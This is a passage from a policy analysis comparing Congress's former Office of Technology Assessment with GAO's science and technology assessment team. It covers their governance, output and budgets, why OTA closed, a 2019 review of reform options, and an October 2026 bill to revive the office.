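GAO has taken over OTA's main product, the long assessment with policy options, but not its place inside Congress. Members of Congress governed OTA, and its only job was to assess technology. GAO's assessors share a team with auditors in a much larger agency, and they deal mostly with committee leaders. Some members and outside researchers therefore want a separate office again, and five House members introduced a bill to create one in October 2026.

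### How the two bodies compare

Congress wanted OTA because it depended on the executive branch for technical advice. Kate Kohn recounts in *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that in the 1960s, committees overseeing research spending relied on experts from the agencies that would spend the money. Kunkle considers the wish for independent advice the most important reason for creating OTA (*New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, 1995). GAO also meets that need because it is part of the legislative branch, as OTA was.

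OTA and GAO differ more in who is in charge. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on OTA's board. A council of outside experts advised OTA, which worked for committees at their request. GAO has no such board. The Comptroller General runs it for a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. In its 2019 plan for STAA, GAO relied instead on outside advisory boards, regular meetings with committee leaders and its "Congressional Protocols", the rules for accepting and prioritising requests.

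OTA's board kept it close to Congress but also caused trouble. Erica Goldman describes the early years in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). By 1977 OTA's first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Board members also had their own aides working inside OTA. The board later stopped taking part in hiring and choosing expert panels, and OTA gradually won the trust of both parties. In 1984 it refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

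Like GAO, OTA published policy options instead of recommendations. Each OTA assessment offered several, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die*. GAO planned to add options in 2019 after hearing from members, congressional staff and others, which brought its assessments closer to OTA's.

| | OTA | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| In charge | Twelve members of Congress | Comptroller General |
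| Staff | About 200 | 116 in STAA in 2021, with 175 projected for 2025; both include auditors |
| Output | Nearly 750 publications in 23 years | 32 assessments and 53 Spotlights from 2019 to February 2025 |
| Main clients | Committees | Committee chairs and ranking members |
| Policy options | Yes | Yes, in most recent assessments |

OTA published about 33 items a year, while GAO's assessments and Spotlights come to about 14. The comparison is rough, because OTA's total includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, and a Spotlight is only two pages long. Before the 2019 reorganisation, GAO's technology group issued one to three major assessments a year. Since then, STAA has averaged about five.

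OTA was also better funded for this work. Its annual budget was a little over $20 million when it closed, which would be worth far more now. GAO expected to spend about $15 million on STAA's salaries and benefits in fiscal 2020, and that covered the team's auditors as well as its assessors.

GAO's technology assessments take a long time, and OTA's were probably no quicker. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), a review that Congress ordered, gives 12 to 24 months as the usual time for a technology assessment. Most of GAO's generative AI reports took about that long or slightly longer. When members of Congress proposed reviving OTA in 2019, they wanted more rapid assessments, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, a summary of their bill.

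### Why did OTA close?

Goldman says OTA was closed because too few members ever used it. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues instead that OTA was "a resounding success" that infuriated the conservative movement, and that Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, closed it as part of the "Contract with America", the party's 1994 election programme.

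Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, gave other reasons at a December 2019 hearing. He recalled that many in his party thought OTA duplicated other sources and had stopped being unbiased (*Experts Needed*, hearing transcript, 2020). Kunkle found that members had worried about duplication since Congress first considered creating the office. That worry alone therefore cannot explain why OTA closed in 1995 and not earlier.

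Gingrich's other cuts support Moran's account. Mika (2012), in *Gingrich Said To Be Pro-Science but Anti-Expertise*, quotes Bruce Bartlett, a former official in Republican administrations, who accused Gingrich of trying to dismantle the congressional bodies whose experts could recognise a bad idea. Low demand for OTA does not explain why Gingrich also cut committee budgets severely and abolished a commission that gave state and local governments a say in Congress.

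But Goldman may still be right about why OTA could not survive the attack. Most likely, a hostile leadership wanted to cut Congress's experts, and OTA had too few regular users to stop it, despite defenders such as the Republican congressman Sherwood Boehlert. GAO is better protected because members value its audits, whatever they think of its assessments.

### Would GAO pass Goldman's test?

Goldman judges advice to Congress by a test from the science policy scholars David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who hold that advice influences decisions only if it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice bears on a choice that members face and reaches them in time. Credible advice is technically sound, and legitimate advice comes from a process that people on different sides accept as fair. Cash and Clark's group found that most attempts to improve one quality weakened the others.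 Goldman thinks OTA became credible and legitimate but never salient.

GAO does fairly well on credibility. It told the National Academy of Public Administration that 48 percent of its assessment staff had doctorates in scientific or technical fields, and it sends drafts to outside experts. The academy interviewed 127 people. Some thought GAO did a good job, but others thought its assessments lacked the depth of OTA's, and some doubted that GAO had a strong reputation among scientists. The interviewees also had no agreed way to measure an assessment's quality, so their disagreement is hard to settle. GAO's credibility on AI is also limited because AI companies would not show it their training data. A new office would meet the same refusals unless Congress gave it the power to compel disclosure.

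GAO's legitimacy depends heavily on its reputation for serving both parties. OTA had a bipartisan board and brought together experts and interested groups who disagreed. GAO also convenes mixed panels, though it listed no patients' representative among the experts it consulted about AI in patient care.

The appointment of a new Comptroller General now puts this reputation at some risk. A bipartisan commission from both chambers normally recommends candidates to the president. Anderson (2026), in *GAO Watchdog*, reports that in early December Senate Republican leaders left President Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland, out of a group of appointments they hoped to confirm. Republican Senator Thom Tillis had objected that the traditional bipartisan process had been abandoned. A Comptroller General whom one party distrusted could damage GAO's assessments as well as its audits, especially since GAO starts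 many assessments on its own initiative.

GAO is weakest on salience. Under its protocols, it gives priority to requests from committee chairs and ranking members (the senior members of the minority party), so a junior member can read an assessment or ask for a briefing but can rarely commission an assessment. STAA provided about 90 technical consultations in 2024, far fewer than the 62,769 confidential requests handled in fiscal 2018 by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions on every subject. The best evidence in GAO's favour is that its experts advised members on draft AI legislation while those members were deciding what to write into law.

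The academy's reviewers found that demand across Congress was highest for quick answers, introductions to outside experts and personal advice. Some members and staff wanted an expert to tell them "you need to do this". Neither OTA nor GAO's assessors have given that kind of advice, and an office that did could quickly lose the trust of members who disliked it.

### GAO, a new office, or both?

In the 2019 review, the academy's five-member panel scored three ways of improving technical advice to Congress on their feasibility, viability and desirability. Feasibility meant low cost and a quick start, viability meant surviving politically without duplicating other work, and desirability meant meeting members' needs.

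| Choice | Feasibility | Viability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen GAO and CRS | High | High | Medium |
| Create a new agency | Medium | Low | High |
| Strengthen both and add an advisory office | Medium | High | High |

The panel recommended the last of these. A small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor would help committees recruit technical staff and look ahead for new issues. The advisor would also lead a council to keep GAO and CRS from duplicating each other's work. GAO would continue to write the assessments, and the panel advised GAO to adapt its organisation and policies to them. The options the panel proposed and scored included a separate assessment group within STAA, more outside review and faster ways of using university experts. The panel also wanted an independent review after two years.

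The new agency's "high" rating for desirability depends on the panel's assumption that it might perform well. The panel admitted that it could not observe an agency that did not exist, but called the assumption reasonable, "if not even generous". The agency's low score for viability was better supported, since some of the opposition that closed OTA might still exist.

*Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) describes how this advice complicated the growing push to restore OTA. House Democrats had proposed $6 million for the office that year (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). In December, Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House science committee, told a committee hearing that GAO was "still far from filling the gap" left by OTA. Lucas was more sceptical of a revival and warned against seeing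 the old office through "rose-colored glasses".

Those who favour GAO can point to its existing team. Appropriators praised GAO's assessments as "objective, rigorous, and timely" (quoted in the R Street Institute's *GAO versus the ghost of OTA*) when they encouraged it to create a more prominent science office. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) favourably describes the resulting team as the source of impartial analysis that Congress needed when dealing with the fragile supply of computer chips. The Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) covers the main proposals, including one for a dedicated assessment centre inside GAO. Such a centre would give the work a clearer identity without the cost of a new agency.

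Others consider GAO's team a useful start. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* called STAA the closest Congress had come to reviving OTA in 24 years, but argued that Congress needed more expertise and resources. The Brookings article *It is time to restore the US Office of Technology Assessment* argues that Congress needs a separate office to provide objective analysis of modern technology. *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019) proposed a modern model for technical advice because Congress had lost much of its ability to absorb it. *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) suggests that AI may be the reason to revive OTA.

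The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* also lists options for Congress that would neither create a new office nor expand GAO, such as paying the National Academies for more assessments or leaving things as they are.

### GAO's answer to its critics

The main doubt about GAO in 2019 was whether its culture suited technology assessment, since auditors look back at whether an agency met a standard and technology assessors have to look ahead and imagine alternatives. GAO officials told the academy's reviewers that the agency had changed its work before. It began in 1921 by checking payment vouchers, and in the early 1970s it hired scientists, actuaries and policy analysts as it expanded into evaluating federal programmes. The reviewers did not find audits and assessments incompatible, but they expected GAO to need time to become the place members of Congress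 turned to with technical questions.

Critics also feared that audits would take staff away from assessments, since the same experts worked on both. GAO acknowledged the risk and said it would write guidance giving priority to assessments. Its output of assessments has grown since then, which suggests that audits have not displaced them.

The academy's panel also wanted more reports that Congress could have within a year, and it found that no agency took responsibility for regular reports on emerging technology. GAO's Spotlights and "On the Horizon" papers now partly meet both needs. The complaint about junior members' access still stands because of how GAO allots its resources.

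GAO's budget may be the greater worry. The academy's panel expected an established agency to shelter technology assessment from political cuts. But in 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, from about $812 million to about $415 million. Congress kept the funding level, but the proposal showed that a large audit agency can also become a target for cuts. GAO expects to shrink even if Congress grants its 2027 request, so any growth in its AI work will probably have to come from within a smaller agency.

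### The bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, in the House. His cosponsors are Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and Republican Jay Obernolte. The 2023 version had 11 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), and did not advance after its introduction.

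The bill would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026) writes in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, report on important trends in science and technology, and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could serve there for up to a year.

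Will says that GAO and CRS have filled in the gaps that OTA left. That is a fairer description than the sponsors give in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). They say that closing OTA stripped Congress of access to unbiased technical expertise, but this overlooks GAO's assessments.

The two-week deadline could make the new office more prominent than OTA was. But CRS already answers questions that quickly, and GAO already writes long assessments. The new office would need to offer something neither does, such as reports that take a few months or technical advice for members too junior to commission work from GAO.

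A revived office would also need funding, and the bill specifies none. The most recent request was for $6 million. In 2019 GAO expected about $15 million to pay for a team of roughly 70, so at the same cost per person $6 million would pay for fewer than 30. They would have to serve 535 senators and representatives, many of whom could have urgent questions about AI at once. Temporary staff paid by their universities would help, but the office would still be much smaller than OTA or STAA.

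By early December the bill appeared to have made no further progress. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.
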